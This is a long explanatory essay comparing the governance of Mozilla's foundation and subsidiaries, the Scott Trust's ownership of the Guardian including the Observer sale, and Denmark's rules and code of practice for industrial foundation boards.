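The Foundation also receives royalties, but from its own subsidiaries, which pay to use the Firefox and Thunderbird names. According to Mozilla, it received $18.6 million in these royalties in 2023, plus $7.8 million in donations and grants. The subsidiaries' payment was about 70% of the Foundation's income but under 4% of the royalties the whole group had earned the year before. Most of the group's royalties paid for the browser or went into savings, which had reached about $1.4 billion by 2025. Mozilla planned to spend about $650 million in 2026, and at that rate the savings would last a little over two years if all income stopped.

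Mozilla's main source of income, Google's payments to be the default search engine in Firefox, came under threat when the US government, having proved that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, asked the court to ban payments for default placement. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, warned that a ban could threaten the existence of independent browsers. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, prohibited exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because a ban would have badly hurt the companies that receive the money. A later order limited default deals to one year, so Mozilla kept the income but had to renegotiate it every year with the maker of a competing browser. Mozilla has no easy substitute for this income, and its current chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, told Axios that it does not have the resources for a search engine of its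 own.

### Brendan Eich's ten days as chief executive

On March 24, 2014, after a search of about a year, the company board made Eich chief executive. He had invented the programming language JavaScript and knew Mozilla's technology as well as anyone. In 2008 he had given $1,000 to the campaign for Proposition 8, a ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. The donation had been public since 2012.

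Three of the board's six directors left around the time of the appointment: Gary Kovacs and John Lilly, both former chief executives of Mozilla, and Ellen Siminoff, who ran an education company. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had wanted an outsider with experience in the mobile industry, where Mozilla was trying to establish an operating system for phones. Mozilla said that two of the three had planned to leave for some time, one since January and the other at the end of the search, whoever got the job. It gave no such explanation for the third, but denied that any of them had left over Proposition 8.

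Both accounts can be partly true, since a director may intend to leave and also dislike the choice of Eich. But if any of the three did oppose him, resigning was a poor way to do it, because it removed their votes from the board and left his appointment in place.

Employees then objected in public. Several of those who called on Eich to step down worked for the Foundation and so did not report to him. The dating site OkCupid asked Firefox users to switch to another browser. Eich promised to uphold Mozilla's policies on inclusion but would not disown the donation. He resigned on April 3. Mozilla said the board had not asked him to leave and had tried to keep him in another senior role.

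The Foundation could have replaced the company board by signing a document, but there is no public sign that it considered doing so. Appealing from one board to the other would have achieved little anyway, because Baker chaired both. Pressure from people with no vote on either board settled the matter in ten days. Nine years later, OpenAI staff used the same kind of pressure to bring back a chief executive.

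It is debatable whether the episode was a failure of governance. The board was entitled to choose a chief executive with unpopular political views, and some people thought Eich should not have lost his job over a private donation. But the directors had two years' notice of how people might react to the donation, and they do not seem to have prepared. Many of Mozilla's staff and users had chosen it for its stated values, and they judged its chief executive by them. The board replaced Eich with Chris Beard, a former head of marketing, and did not change its own structure.

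### Mitchell Baker on both boards

Beard left at the end of 2019. Baker took over his job, temporarily at first and permanently from April 2020, while still chairing both boards.

So for almost four years she chaired both the board that supervised her and the board above it. She had only one vote on each, and the other directors could have outvoted her. But a chair usually sets the agenda and has a large say in who joins the board, and any director who thought she was doing badly as chief executive had to raise it at a meeting she ran.

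The Corporation, which had roughly 1,000 employees, laid off about 70 people in January 2020 and about 250 more that August. Baker said that the pandemic had made the earlier plans unworkable. Her pay rose from about $2.5 million in 2018 to nearly $7 million in 2022, according to the Foundation's tax filings. *Mozilla names new CEO as it doubles down on data privacy* (Brady, 2024) reported that Firefox's share of the browser market, once more than 30%, was down to low single digits by early 2024.

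Critics concluded from these facts that Mozilla was rewarding failure. Baker had answered earlier complaints by saying that comparable jobs elsewhere paid about five times as much as hers. That may have been true, and any chief executive would have struggled to win back users from Google, which promotes Chrome on its search page. Still, the structure could not provide a convincing judge of whether she deserved her pay. Baker may well have stayed out of every discussion of it, but the directors who set it served under her, and so did the foundation directors who could have replaced them.

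Baker stepped down as chief executive on February 8, 2024. She told Brady that the decision was her own. Silicon Republic's *Mitchell Baker steps down as Mozilla CEO to become chair* (2024) quotes her statement that running the business and overseeing the wider mission each needed "dedicated full-time leadership". Her critics had been saying something similar, although she presented it as a question of workload. She stayed on as chair, so for another year the new chief executive reported to a board that Baker led.

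### The changes of 2023 to 2025

By then the Foundation had begun to change its own board. In December 2023 it named four new directors: Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official; Edwin Macharia, a consultant who had led a large development advisory firm; Zain Habboo of the International Rescue Committee; and Raffi Krikorian, a technologist who had worked at Twitter and Uber. The six-month search had originally been for three people.

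The announcement came less than two weeks after Altman's return to OpenAI, whose board then had three members, all white men. Mark Surman, the Foundation's president, compared the two boards in an interview for *Mozilla adds 4 new directors from diverse backgrounds to its nonprofit board* (MacLellan, 2023). He said that OpenAI had promised to develop AI for everybody and then chosen directors from "the tiniest possible slice of humanity". MacLellan added that recruiting a diverse board is only a first step, and could be largely for show if the board's culture does not change.

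The bigger step came in February 2025, when Baker left both boards and each got its own chair. Nicole Wong, a privacy lawyer who had been a foundation director for eight years, became chair of the Foundation. Kerry Cooper, a retail executive with two years on the company board, became chair of the Corporation. Mozilla attributed the changes to "major headwinds" in its finances and its mission, and did not mention the criticism of Baker's pay or of her three posts. It said that 40% of its directors had joined since 2022, which is about six of the 16 across all its boards.

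Surman also set up and chaired a Leadership Council of the top executives of each Mozilla organization. Its job was to coordinate the organizations, because by then the Foundation owned an email company, an AI company and a venture fund as well as the browser maker. Such a council can prevent duplicated work, but it cannot supervise its own members.

Mozilla took much longer than planned to find a permanent chief executive. When Laura Chambers, a company director, took over from Baker, she said she did not want to keep the job and intended to move back to Australia later in 2024. She ended up holding it for 22 months. On December 16, 2025, Mozilla promoted Enzor-DeMeo, who had joined the year before to run Firefox, to chief executive, and Chambers returned to the company board, as Bloomberg Government's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025) reported.

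The Corporation now has a chief executive who does not chair the board that can dismiss him. That is the clearest improvement, and it is common in ordinary companies. Two other changes are less reassuring. According to Mozilla, Chambers, the previous chief executive, chairs the company board's compensation committee, which considers her successor's pay. And some of the people recruited to supervise management have joined it. Krikorian is now Mozilla's chief technology officer, and Amy Keating, a foundation director from 2023 to 2026, is its chief operating officer. Mohamed Nanabhay, who runs the venture fund, is also a former foundation director, according to Mozilla's list of leaders. Directors who know an organization well can make good executives, but a director who may want a job there has a reason not to annoy the people who would offer it.

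### A third board in 2026

In June 2026 Mozilla finished setting up a nonprofit called Mozilla.org, which now owns the companies and trademarks that the Foundation used to own. It also sets long-term strategy and decides how much money each part of the group receives. Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we* likened Mozilla.org to a strategic endowment and said the new structure would make it easier to direct resources as AI changes the web. The Foundation is still formally at the top, since it appoints a majority of the new board and includes Mozilla.org in its consolidated accounts. Mozilla has promised that the group will "always remain non-profit owned and controlled".

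The table shows who sat where in the second half of 2026, according to Mozilla's published lists for the Foundation, Mozilla.org and the Corporation.

| People | Foundation | Mozilla.org | Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Surman | Director | President, but not a director | Director |
| Nicole Wong, Zain Habboo, Edwin Macharia, Alondra Nelson, Helen Turvey | Directors | Directors | None |
| Kerry Cooper, Kristin Skogen Lund | None | Directors | Directors; Cooper is chair |
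| Bob Lisbonne, Jane Silber | None | Directors | None |
| Laura Chambers, Jambu Palaniappan, David Parry-Jones | None | None | Directors |

Five of Mozilla.org's nine directors, a bare majority, are also foundation directors. The sixth foundation director is Surman, the president of Mozilla.org. The foundation board chooses most of Mozilla.org's directors, so these five directors and the executive they oversee make those appointments. Nobody outside the group could stop them from reappointing themselves.

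The flow of money has also changed. The Foundation used to own the Firefox name and collect royalties on it. Now Mozilla.org owns the name and gives the Foundation an annual operating grant, so the Foundation depends on an organization it oversees for much of its budget. This may never cause a dispute while the same five people make up a majority of one board and nearly all of the other. But if the memberships drifted apart, a Foundation board that wanted to discipline Mozilla.org would be confronting the people who set its grant.

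There is a reasonable case for the overlap. Mozilla wants its browser, its AI tools and its grants to serve one mission, and shared directors make it less likely that one part will pursue its own goals. OpenAI has gone further, with nearly the same people on its foundation and company boards. Mozilla's browser company is still fairly separate, since Surman is the only person on both the foundation board and the company board. He chairs neither and, unlike Baker, does not run the Corporation. But he is the chief executive of its owner, sits on the committee that nominates its directors, and is one of the six people at the top of the whole structure.

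Mozilla's announcements of its changes also mention no limit on how long directors may serve. An old version of the Mozilla Foundation's *About the Foundation* lists Turvey and Lisbonne as directors in 2017, under Baker, and Wong joined at about that time. The ten-year rule that Pennsylvania imposed on the Hershey trustees would soon force all three out, if it had not already.

### Whether outsiders can tell

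Mozilla publishes more than many charities. The Mozilla Foundation's *Annual Reports and Financials* links to its articles, bylaws, tax filings and audited accounts, and anyone can look up who sits on each board. These records are enough to confirm that Baker has left, the boards have separate chairs and new people have joined.

The accounts are less helpful about the relationship between the organizations. thelibre.news tried to trace Mozilla's money entity by entity and found that the audited statements combine the Foundation with its subsidiaries, so a reader cannot easily tell what each one earns. The Foundation's tax filing covers it separately but appears long after the events it describes. A social media user called BohwaZ found $6.2 million for Baker in one filing and wondered whether it was an error, since she had left the chief executive's post in February 2024. The figure was most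 likely for 2023, when she still held the post.

Mozilla publishes nothing that shows whether its new directors ever refuse management anything. Outsiders cannot see how the boards voted on the creation of Mozilla.org, whether anyone objected, or how the directors will decide the Foundation's annual grant. Hershey's trustees must at least send their state's attorney general the names of nominees before electing them. California's attorney general also supervises charities, but has played no public part in any of Mozilla's changes. The Foundation also has no members who could ask questions at an annual meeting.

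Results are only a rough guide to how well a board governs. Mozilla reported about 200 million monthly Firefox users in its 2025 report, and TechSpot's *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap* (2026) found in June that the browser was still losing millions of users a month. Given Chrome's strength, a better board might not have prevented that. Revenue is a fairer test, because Mozilla has its own three-year strategy, running to 2028, to earn from more sources and rely less on search. If Google's share of revenue is still above 80% when the 2028 accounts appear, the new boards will have missed a target they chose, and they will again decide whether anyone should leave.

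## How does the Scott Trust protect the Guardian, and who can check it?

The Scott Trust owns every share of Guardian Media Group, the company that publishes the Guardian. The trust's directors choose the editor, stay out of editorial decisions and cover the newspaper's losses from an endowment, which was worth £1.35 billion in March 2026. The arrangement has kept commercial proprietors from owning the Guardian since 1936. But no outsider has the legal power to hold the directors to their purpose. When they decided to sell the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, staff went on strike for two days, but the sale went ahead.

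### From family company to trust

C. P. Scott edited the Guardian, then called the Manchester Guardian, for 57 years and bought it in 1907. Scott (1921) wrote in *A Hundred Years*, an essay for the paper's centenary, that a newspaper "has to pay in the material sense in order to live". He wanted the editor and the business manager to march hand in hand, with the editor "just an inch or two in advance".

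Scott and his son Edward died in quick succession, leaving the family with a heavy bill for death duties. In 1936 another son, John, gave up the family's financial interest and put all his shares into a trust. Tax was part of the motive, as it was for many Danish founders. Forgan (2011), who then chaired the trust, set out this history in *Witness Statement of Dame Elizabeth Forgan OBE* for the Leveson Inquiry, a public investigation into the conduct of the British press. The 1936 deed required the company to carry on "as nearly as may be upon the same principles" as before, and that was still the only instruction a new editor received when she gave her statement.

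A second trust replaced the first in 1948. From then on the trustees chose their own successors. By custom, one trustee was a working Guardian journalist.

### Why the trust became a company

In October 2008 the trustees themselves decided to wind up the trust and moved its shares into a new company, The Scott Trust Limited. Ponsford (2008), in *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years*, quoted their legal reason, that a non-charitable trust has a "finite lifespan" and a limited company does not.

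English law lets a charitable trust last forever but limits how long a private trust can tie up property. The limit stops people from controlling wealth long after they die, when the living might use it better. The Scott Trust counted as private because keeping one newspaper in business is not a charitable purpose. Its trustees had committed to protect the Guardian forever, but the trust would one day expire, and its shares would then have had to go to somebody.

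Becoming a charity would also have solved the problem, but an English charity may not support a political party, and the Guardian regularly advises its readers how to vote. A company could last indefinitely and leave the paper free to endorse political parties.

The name stayed almost the same, but the nine trustees' successors are now company directors. They are the foundation board here, and the directors of Guardian Media Group are the company board. Like Mozilla, the group has no outside shareholders.

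### What the company's constitution fixes

A company normally exists to enrich its shareholders, so the lawyers had to prevent the new one from doing so. According to Forgan, it may not pay dividends, and if it closes, its assets must go to a body with a similar purpose. The Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) states that five of the directors each hold 200 of the 1,000 shares, with no right to benefit from them. Any of them who leaves the board must immediately transfer the shares to another director. According to the same report, nobody ultimately controls the group.

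Directors receive modest fees. In the year to March 2025 most got £14,000 and the chair got £68,000, whereas a Hershey trustee could receive $110,000 even under the state's stricter rules. The group also paid five directors a total of £92,000 for other services, at ordinary commercial rates, and paid one director's partner £24,000. These payments show that the ban on private gain covers profits and assets but still allows paid work.

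The Scott Trust's core purpose is to "secure and preserve the financial position and editorial independence of the Guardian in perpetuity". A subsidiary purpose is to promote press freedom and liberal journalism in Britain and elsewhere, but only as far as this is consistent with the core purpose.

Forgan told the inquiry that nobody can amend the core purpose, and that converting the trust into a company had strengthened the Guardian's protection. On paper she was right, because the purpose no longer has an expiry date. But the company's members may be able to change it. Shareholders can normally change an English company's articles by a 75% vote. A company can entrench an article by setting stricter conditions, but under the Companies Act 2006 even an entrenched article can be changed if all the members agree or a court orders it. It is uncertain whether this provision overrides a complete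 ban written in 2008, before that part of the Act came into force. If it does, the Scott Trust's members, who are the five directors holding its shares, could lawfully rewrite the purpose by unanimous agreement.

The directors may never need to change the protected core purpose, because its wording is so short. In 1992 the trustees committed themselves to a "quality national newspaper" with no party affiliation, faithful to its liberal tradition and run for profit. The core purpose includes none of this, although it tells directors to take into account how their predecessors pursued it. The directors could end the printed paper or stop trying to make a profit without amending the core purpose.

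### How directors join and leave

The governance framework published by the Scott Trust (2025) is the most detailed account of how the directors work. The board adopted it in 2019 and last revised it in February 2024. The board may have between eight and 18 directors, though the normal maximum is 12. A committee recommends candidates, and in Forgan's time a new director needed the votes of 75% of the existing ones. That threshold stops a bare majority from filling the board with allies, but it also lets a minority keep out someone with unwelcome views.

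Most Scott Trust directors serve five years and may serve five more. Serving longer requires "exceptional circumstances" and the votes of 75% of the other directors. The chair can stay on the board for up to 15 years, and a member of the Scott family for up to 20. At Hershey, the ten-year limit was only a custom, which three trustees ignored, until the state put it in writing. The Scott Trust's directors put their own limit in writing without being forced to, but they also decide when to waive it.

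The Guardian's editor in chief sits on the Scott Trust's board while in office. The directors also appoint one working Guardian journalist, after an advisory vote of the staff, for no more than five years. This journalist is a full director with the same duty of confidentiality as the rest, and is explicitly not the staff's representative. The chief executive of Guardian Media Group was also a director in 2011, but is not on the 2025 list. The trust and the group have separate chairs, which avoids Mozilla's old problem of one person chairing both boards. Each chair attends the other's board meetings without a vote, which keeps both boards informed.

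### Powers over the editor and the business

The framework divides decisions between the trust, Guardian Media Group and the editor.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing, paying and dismissing the editor in chief | The trust's directors | The group's pay committee reviews the editor's salary and makes a recommendation |
| What the Guardian publishes | The editor in chief | The trust's chair gets early warning of serious risks to the paper's reputation |
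| Appointing the chair of Guardian Media Group | The trust's directors | Two of the group's non-executive directors help to recommend a candidate |
| Appointing the group's chief executive | The group's board | The trust's chair and the editor give their views |
| Three-year plan and annual budget | The trust's directors give final approval | The chief executive and the editor draft them; the group's board recommends them |
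| Selling a significant part of the Guardian, or changing its business model | 75% of the trust's directors | The group's board handles smaller deals |

As the only shareholder, the trust can also dismiss any of the group's directors. If the two boards cannot settle a dispute, the trust's directors have the last word, and an editor in conflict with the company board can appeal to them. Forgan thought such an appeal would probably be a sign that the trust had failed, and that the editor would not be certain to win.

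Forgan wrote that the directors have "only one disciplinary measure" against the editor, which is dismissal. Once a year the editor tells them what the paper hopes to achieve and how it performed against the previous year's aims. They do not discuss its political line. Forgan saw an advantage in having only one sanction, because a director who dislikes an article must either propose dismissing the editor or keep quiet. The drawback is that the directors have no formal sanction for a serious problem that does not warrant dismissal.

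The trust appoints a readers' editor, who provides a milder check on the journalism itself by investigating complaints about the Guardian's work and publishing the findings. In 2011 only the trust could dismiss the readers' editor, and a reader who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to an external ombudsman. The framework now provides for a review panel, whose members the trust appoints on the editor's advice.

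### Selling other businesses to pay for the newspaper

For most of its history, the trust paid for the Guardian with profits from other companies in the same group, which in 2008 included part of the magazine publisher Emap. The largest source of the trust's present wealth was Trader Media Group, which published the car-sales magazine Auto Trader. The Scott Trust (2018) traces the endowment to the sale of a minority stake in that business in 2007. The trust put £200 million of the proceeds into a mixed portfolio from the middle of 2008, during the financial crisis. The endowment then grew through investment returns and further injections of cash.

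Hershey's trustees tried to diversify in 2002 and the state stopped them, so the school still depends heavily on one company's shares. The Scott Trust was free to sell its profitable businesses and keep the loss-making Guardian, because no attorney general or local law prevented this and the purpose in its constitution protected only the Guardian.

Guardian Media Group used to hold the endowment that its managers spend from. After a governance review in 2021, the trust created a separate subsidiary to hold the endowment and finished moving the assets there in the year to March 2024, according to Scott Trust Endowment (2024). The subsidiary's board must include the trust's chair and the subsidiary's chief investment officer, and can have up to three independent directors. It advises the trust on whether the fund can afford what Guardian Media Group requests, so people who don't run the newspaper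 review its managers' requests first.

The accounts for the year to March 2025 show that the newspaper business needed £24.3 million in cash, down from £36.5 million a year earlier. The fund that supplies this cash keeps its value if its annual return, after inflation and costs, is at least the amount taken divided by the fund's value. That was 2.9% in the year to March 2024 (£36.5 million out of £1,274.9 million). With £24.3 million a year and the latest value of £1.35 billion, it is 1.8%. A diversified portfolio should return that much over the long run, but not every year. The fund shrank by £28.6 million in the year to March 2025, slightly more than the business needed, and then grew by about £100 million in the following year. About 39% of it was in assets without a market price in March 2025, so its value is partly an estimate.

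The Guardian's finances are also safer than Mozilla's because its reserves would last longer and its income comes from far more people. It spends around £300 million a year, so its endowment would last about four and a half years if all other income stopped, compared with a little over two for Mozilla's savings. Ponsford (2026), in *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation*, reported that the Guardian had 1.4 million regular digital supporters, and that they and other online readers paid it £126 million in the year to March 2026. The Guardian has no paywall, so many of them are paying for something they could read for free.

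### The sale of the Observer

Guardian Media Group bought the Observer in 1993. The Observer shared the Guardian's values and its editor in chief, but Forgan noted in 2011 that the duty to preserve the Guardian in perpetuity did not extend to the Observer. That exception became important in 2024, when the trust agreed to sell the Observer to Tortoise Media, a much younger news company.

The Scott Trust explained in its accounts that the Guardian and the Observer faced "different challenges which need different solutions". The Observer needed money and a digital presence, which the trust admitted was long overdue, while the Guardian's managers wanted to concentrate on growing online and abroad. The directors also thought that a second owner investing in liberal journalism would be good for liberal journalism in general. None of this suggests an emergency, since the endowment could have supported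 the Observer for years. The group selling the paper had also been responsible for the overdue digital investment.

The sale of the Observer to Tortoise closed on April 22, 2025, for cash and Tortoise shares. The trust also invested in Tortoise that day, which brought its stake to 9%, and took a seat on the board. Tortoise promised to protect the Observer's editorial independence and to honor the trust's liberal values and journalistic standards in its editorial code. A 9% stake is too small to block a change to an English company's articles on its own, since that takes more than 25% of the votes. Unless the contract of sale gives the trust stronger rights, it depends on Tortoise to keep the promise.

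Newsjunkie's *Scott Trust Limited* records that staff opposed the sale and held a two-day strike. They could stop work, argue their case in public and lobby the directors, one of whom was a journalist like them, but they could not vote on the sale or call a meeting of the trust. They were not beneficiaries, so they had no basis for a lawsuit like the one Hershey's alumni tried. British company law requires directors to consider employees' interests, but directors owe that duty to the company, so employees cannot enforce it.

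Opponents of the Observer's sale had their best chance of stopping it in a vote of the Scott Trust's directors. Under the trust's articles, 75% of the directors must approve the disposal of a significant part of the Guardian or the end of any significant business activity. The Observer brought in about £18 million a year in print revenue, so the rule probably applied. If all 12 directors voted, four could have blocked the sale. The trust's report on the year gives the reasons for the sale but not the vote.

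Staff pressure had worked at Mozilla in 2014 and at OpenAI in 2023, but it failed at the Guardian. OpenAI's employees could credibly threaten to take most of the company's value to Microsoft. A strike over the Observer mainly disrupted a paper that the directors had already decided to part with, and the trust had more than £1.2 billion behind it. The directors' independence from advertisers and proprietors also made it harder for their own staff to pressure them.

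A year later the sale looked like a financial success for the Guardian. Group revenue rose by £6 million to £282 million even though it no longer included the Observer's print income, so the remaining business grew by roughly 9%. Editorial headcount fell from 913 to 865, partly because staff moved to Tortoise and partly through redundancies. The directors had also argued that the Observer would be better off, but these figures don't show whether it is.

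### Whom the directors answer to

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, has no authority over the Scott Trust because the trust is not a charity. It does supervise the Guardian Foundation, a small charity that runs news literacy classes and helps to train journalists. The trust founded it and is its main funder. The foundation's income was £1.9 million in the year to March 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *The Guardian Foundation*. The endowment that supports the newspaper is about 700 times that amount and has no equivalent supervisor. The trust must file annual accounts with Companies House, the registrar of companies (*Company Overview for THE SCOTT TRUST LIMITED (06706464)*), but the registrar does not judge whether the directors are serving the trust's purpose.

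The argument for this freedom is that the Guardian investigates ministers, police forces and public bodies. If an arm of the state could investigate or remove the paper's owners, a minister could use that power to put pressure on the paper, and anyone it had embarrassed could lodge a complaint. Even an honest regulator could make the directors cautious about backing an editor in a fight with the government. Charity law would also restrict the paper's political opinions. Forgan admitted that it had been hard to devise clear accountability that did not interfere with the editor's freedom, and she put more faith in the organization's culture than in structures and sanctions.

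The case against this arrangement is that the directors choose one another, own the shares in name, write the framework and judge whether they have followed it. They owe their fiduciary duties to the company, and generally only a company or its members can sue over a breach. The members are five of the directors. The company secretary reports at least once a year on whether the group has complied with the framework, and the board reviews its own effectiveness at least every two years, but the directors themselves receive both reports. If they began to waste the endowment or appoint their friends, journalists could expose them and an auditor could object to the accounts, but neither could remove them.

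I find the first argument convincing about journalism and much less so about money.

A Danish-style supervisor, who checks legality and cannot overrule business decisions, could examine the endowment's spending and the directors' fees without reviewing the newspaper's journalism. This would be easier now that the endowment has its own company and accounts. But the power to remove directors would be a problem, because it would give the supervisor some influence over who appoints the editor. An outside examiner who could only publish findings would avoid this problem, but would have to rely on public embarrassment to get the directors to act.

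Readers can already apply a blunter kind of pressure by ending their payments. If one in five of those who pay online stopped, the group would lose about £25 million a year, as much as its whole cash shortfall in the year to March 2025. But readers cannot direct that pressure at a single decision, and most of them probably know little about the trust. In the year after the Observer deal closed, the number of regular supporters rose by 116,000 and their payments helped to lift online reader revenue by 17%, which suggests that few readers stopped paying because of the sale.

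## How does Denmark keep the boards of its industrial foundations in order?

Denmark has a special statute for industrial foundations, a code of good practice that every foundation board must respond to point by point each year, and a state supervisor that checks whether boards follow the law and their charters. These rules deal with many of the problems at Hershey and Mozilla, including high pay, long service and directors who supervise themselves. Danish foundation-controlled companies do about as well as other companies on average, but researchers have not shown that the rules are the reason.

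### The size of the sector

The largest foundation-controlled companies in Denmark are Novo Nordisk, the shipping group A. P. Møller-Mærsk and the brewer Carlsberg. Foundations also control the pump maker Grundfos, the window maker Velux, and the engineering consultancies Rambøll and COWI. The Center for Corporate Governance's *FAQ* repeats an old official count of about 1,200 industrial foundations, of which perhaps 100 were economically important.

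Thomsen (2018) reviewed the research on these companies in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*. His 2017 estimate is that they account for 5% of Danish employment, 10% of the value added by Danish businesses, and half of the country's research and development. The *FAQ* puts their share of employment at 22%, but many of those workers are abroad. The companies' 70% share of the stock market depends heavily on Novo Nordisk's share price, so it can change a lot in a year.

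### How a founder makes an industrial foundation

Denmark had no general law on foundations until January 1, 1985, according to *Et rids over udviklingen i de civil- og skatteretlige regler* (Feldthusen, 2026), a legal history written for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary. Parliament rewrote the rules for industrial foundations in 2014, and the new Act on Commercial Foundations took effect in 2015. The text in force in 2025 (Retsinformation, *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*) defines a foundation partly by the irrevocable gift, its separate legal personality and a board independent of the founder. The foundation must also be able to pursue its purposes for many years, typically at least ten, according to Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024).

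The founder writes a charter that states the foundation's purpose, its capital, the number of directors, how they are chosen, and what the foundation will do with its profits. The capital must be at least 300,000 kroner, or roughly $45,000. Once the founder has paid it in and the foundation has a board and an auditor, the foundation can register. Until it registers, it cannot own anything or sign a contract, and anyone who signs one on its behalf is personally liable.

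The Act also limits what founders can do for their descendants. A charter may give family members first claim on the foundation's grants or on jobs in its companies, but the privilege covers only people alive when the foundation began and one generation born later. This limit does not apply to board seats, so a family can keep a seat indefinitely.

Danish lawyers distinguish the activity goal, which concerns the company, from the donation goal, which concerns charity. Most industrial foundations have both. *Foundation Governance*, a 2020 statement by the Novo Nordisk Foundation, lists the foundation's first object as providing a stable basis for the business and research of Novo Nordisk and the enzyme maker Novozymes, followed by support for medical research and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The order matters in a dispute, because Danish directors who defend the company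 may be carrying out their foundation's purpose. Hershey's trustees had to stretch theirs to keep the chocolate company for the sake of the town, because the deed mentions only the school.

A charter can also allow exceptions to its main rule. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's board must block any sale of the A shares that give the foundation control, but it may give up control in a merger or a share issue if it thinks the companies need this to stay internationally competitive. Even then, it must try to keep a material influence.

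A foundation's board cannot change its charter without the agreement of the supervisor, the Danish Business Authority, and a change of purpose has also needed the consent of a second agency. In June 2026 the business minister proposed to drop the second consent. Lidegaard (2026), in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, his statement to parliament, presented the bill mainly as a way to reduce the burden on foundations. A board would still have to persuade the supervisor that the old purpose had become impossible, very difficult or unsuitable to pursue. The Scott Trust's directors, by contrast, have no outside body to persuade.

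### What the Act requires of a board

A foundation board must have at least three members, not counting any whom employees elect. The board may hire executives, but they cannot make up a majority of its members or serve as its chair or deputy chair. The chair and deputy chair also cannot be executives of a company that the foundation controls, unless the supervisor makes an exception. Under these rules, Mitchell Baker would have needed an exception to run Mozilla's company while chairing the foundation above it, as she did for almost four years.

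The founder and close relatives cannot form a majority of the board without the supervisor's consent. Managers of a controlled company cannot appoint anyone to the foundation board, since they could otherwise choose the people who oversee them. Thomsen describes this problem in the Netherlands, where listed companies set up foundations to defend against takeovers, and company managers influence or effectively control those foundations. When Ahold, a large retailer, had an accounting scandal, a foundation of this kind held 63% of its votes.

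The Act limits directors' pay to what is usual for the kind and amount of work and prudent given the foundation's finances, but it sets no fixed maximum. The supervisor can cut a fee that it finds too high. Pennsylvania had to negotiate a ceiling for Hershey's trustees after their pay became a scandal. Danish directors also may not take part in decisions about contracts or lawsuits in which they have a significant personal interest that could conflict with the foundation's. The chair may not do other work for the foundation unless there is a special need.

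Some of the most useful rules give power to individual directors. Any director can demand a meeting, require the auditor to attend, and have an objection to a decision recorded in the minutes. Robert Heist, who sued his colleagues at Hershey's school for financial records, might have got further with these rights than he did by asking for them.

The auditor must also tell the supervisor at once if they find a significant breach of the Act or the charter, or good reason to suspect that directors or executives may face liability for harming the foundation. The published terms of the Hershey settlements contain no equivalent requirement.

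Employees of Danish companies above a modest size can elect some of the directors, and the Act extends this right to foundations. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, employees of its companies elect three directors for four-year terms, and the other six directors choose one another. Unless the charter says otherwise, employee directors take part only in matters that concern the business and have no say in choosing the other directors. This gives staff information and a vote, which the Guardian's staff did not have when the Scott Trust sold the Observer, but it does not let them change who is in charge.

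### The code of practice

The Act also requires each board to state every year how it follows the recommendations of the Committee on Foundation Governance. The Committee published the first set in 2014 and revised it in 2020. The current version, *Anbefalinger for god Fondsledelse 2025*, dates from December 2024 and has 19 recommendations. The table compares the most important ones with the corresponding rules in the Act.

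| Subject | What the Act requires | What the Committee recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directors | The chair and deputy chair may not be executives of the company without the supervisor's consent | Most foundation directors should not be directors or executives of the company |
| Independence | The founder's close family may not be a majority without the supervisor's consent | At least a third of the directors should be independent, leaving out those whom employees elect |
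| Length of service | No fixed limit | Renewable terms of two to four years and a published age limit |
| Choice of chair | The board elects its chair | The board should hold this election every year |
| Pay | Usual for the work and prudent for the foundation | Fixed fees without bonuses, and yearly publication of what each person receives from the foundation and its companies |
| Evaluation | No specific rule | A yearly review of the board, the chair and each member |

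The Committee recommends limiting overlap because a foundation needs some distance between the two boards to look after its interests as an owner and control the company's managers. It makes an exception for wholly owned holding companies that only hold shares. Mozilla's foundation and company boards, which share one director, would easily satisfy this recommendation, but OpenAI's nearly identical boards would not.

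A director can lose independent status for having been a senior manager of the foundation or an important subsidiary in the past three years, running an organization that receives large grants from the foundation, or serving for more than 12 years. Such a director can stay on the board but no longer counts towards the independent third. This is gentler than the rule at Hershey, where trustees normally have to leave after ten years.

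The Committee recommends a minimum term of two years because new directors need time to learn the job, but the minimum also protects dissenters. In Denmark only the supervisor can remove a foundation director during a term, so the other directors cannot remove a colleague who annoys them before the term ends. Hershey's trustees, by contrast, must win re-election from their colleagues every year.

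### How "comply or explain" works

A board must state in the annual report or on the foundation's website whether it follows each recommendation. If it departs from one, it must explain why and describe what it does instead. HjulmandKaptain's *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*, a guide from a Danish law firm, stresses that a departure is not a breach of the rules. The supervisor can order a board to explain itself if the board does not address a recommendation, gives no reason for a departure, or gives one that is obviously groundless or meaningless.

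The LEO Foundation, which controls the drug maker LEO Pharma, reported full compliance in its *Recommendations on foundation governance* (2026). It has seven directors, not counting employee representatives, and six of them are independent. One of the seven sits on LEO Pharma's board, and all seven sit on the board of the holding company between the foundation and LEO Pharma, which the Committee allows. Directors serve two-year terms and must retire at 75. An ordinary director receives 175,000 kroner a year, about $27,000, and the chair receives three times as much.

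In its 2020 statement, the Novo Nordisk Foundation explained why it departs from the recommendations by appointing directors for one year at a time. The board said this made it easier to coordinate succession across the foundation, its committees and its companies. That reason is sensible, and the authorities had approved the change in 2004. But one-year terms also give the elected directors the same yearly chance as Hershey's trustees to drop a dissenter, which the statement does not discuss. The foundation also said in 2020 that it supported company chairs who were independent of it. Five years later, it replaced much of Novo Nordisk's board.

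*Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* (2025), an article in a Nordic company law journal, reports 85% overall compliance in the Committee's 2024 survey, with the highest rates among large foundations. There were 17 recommendations at the time, so the average foundation departed from two or three. Compliance has been rising.

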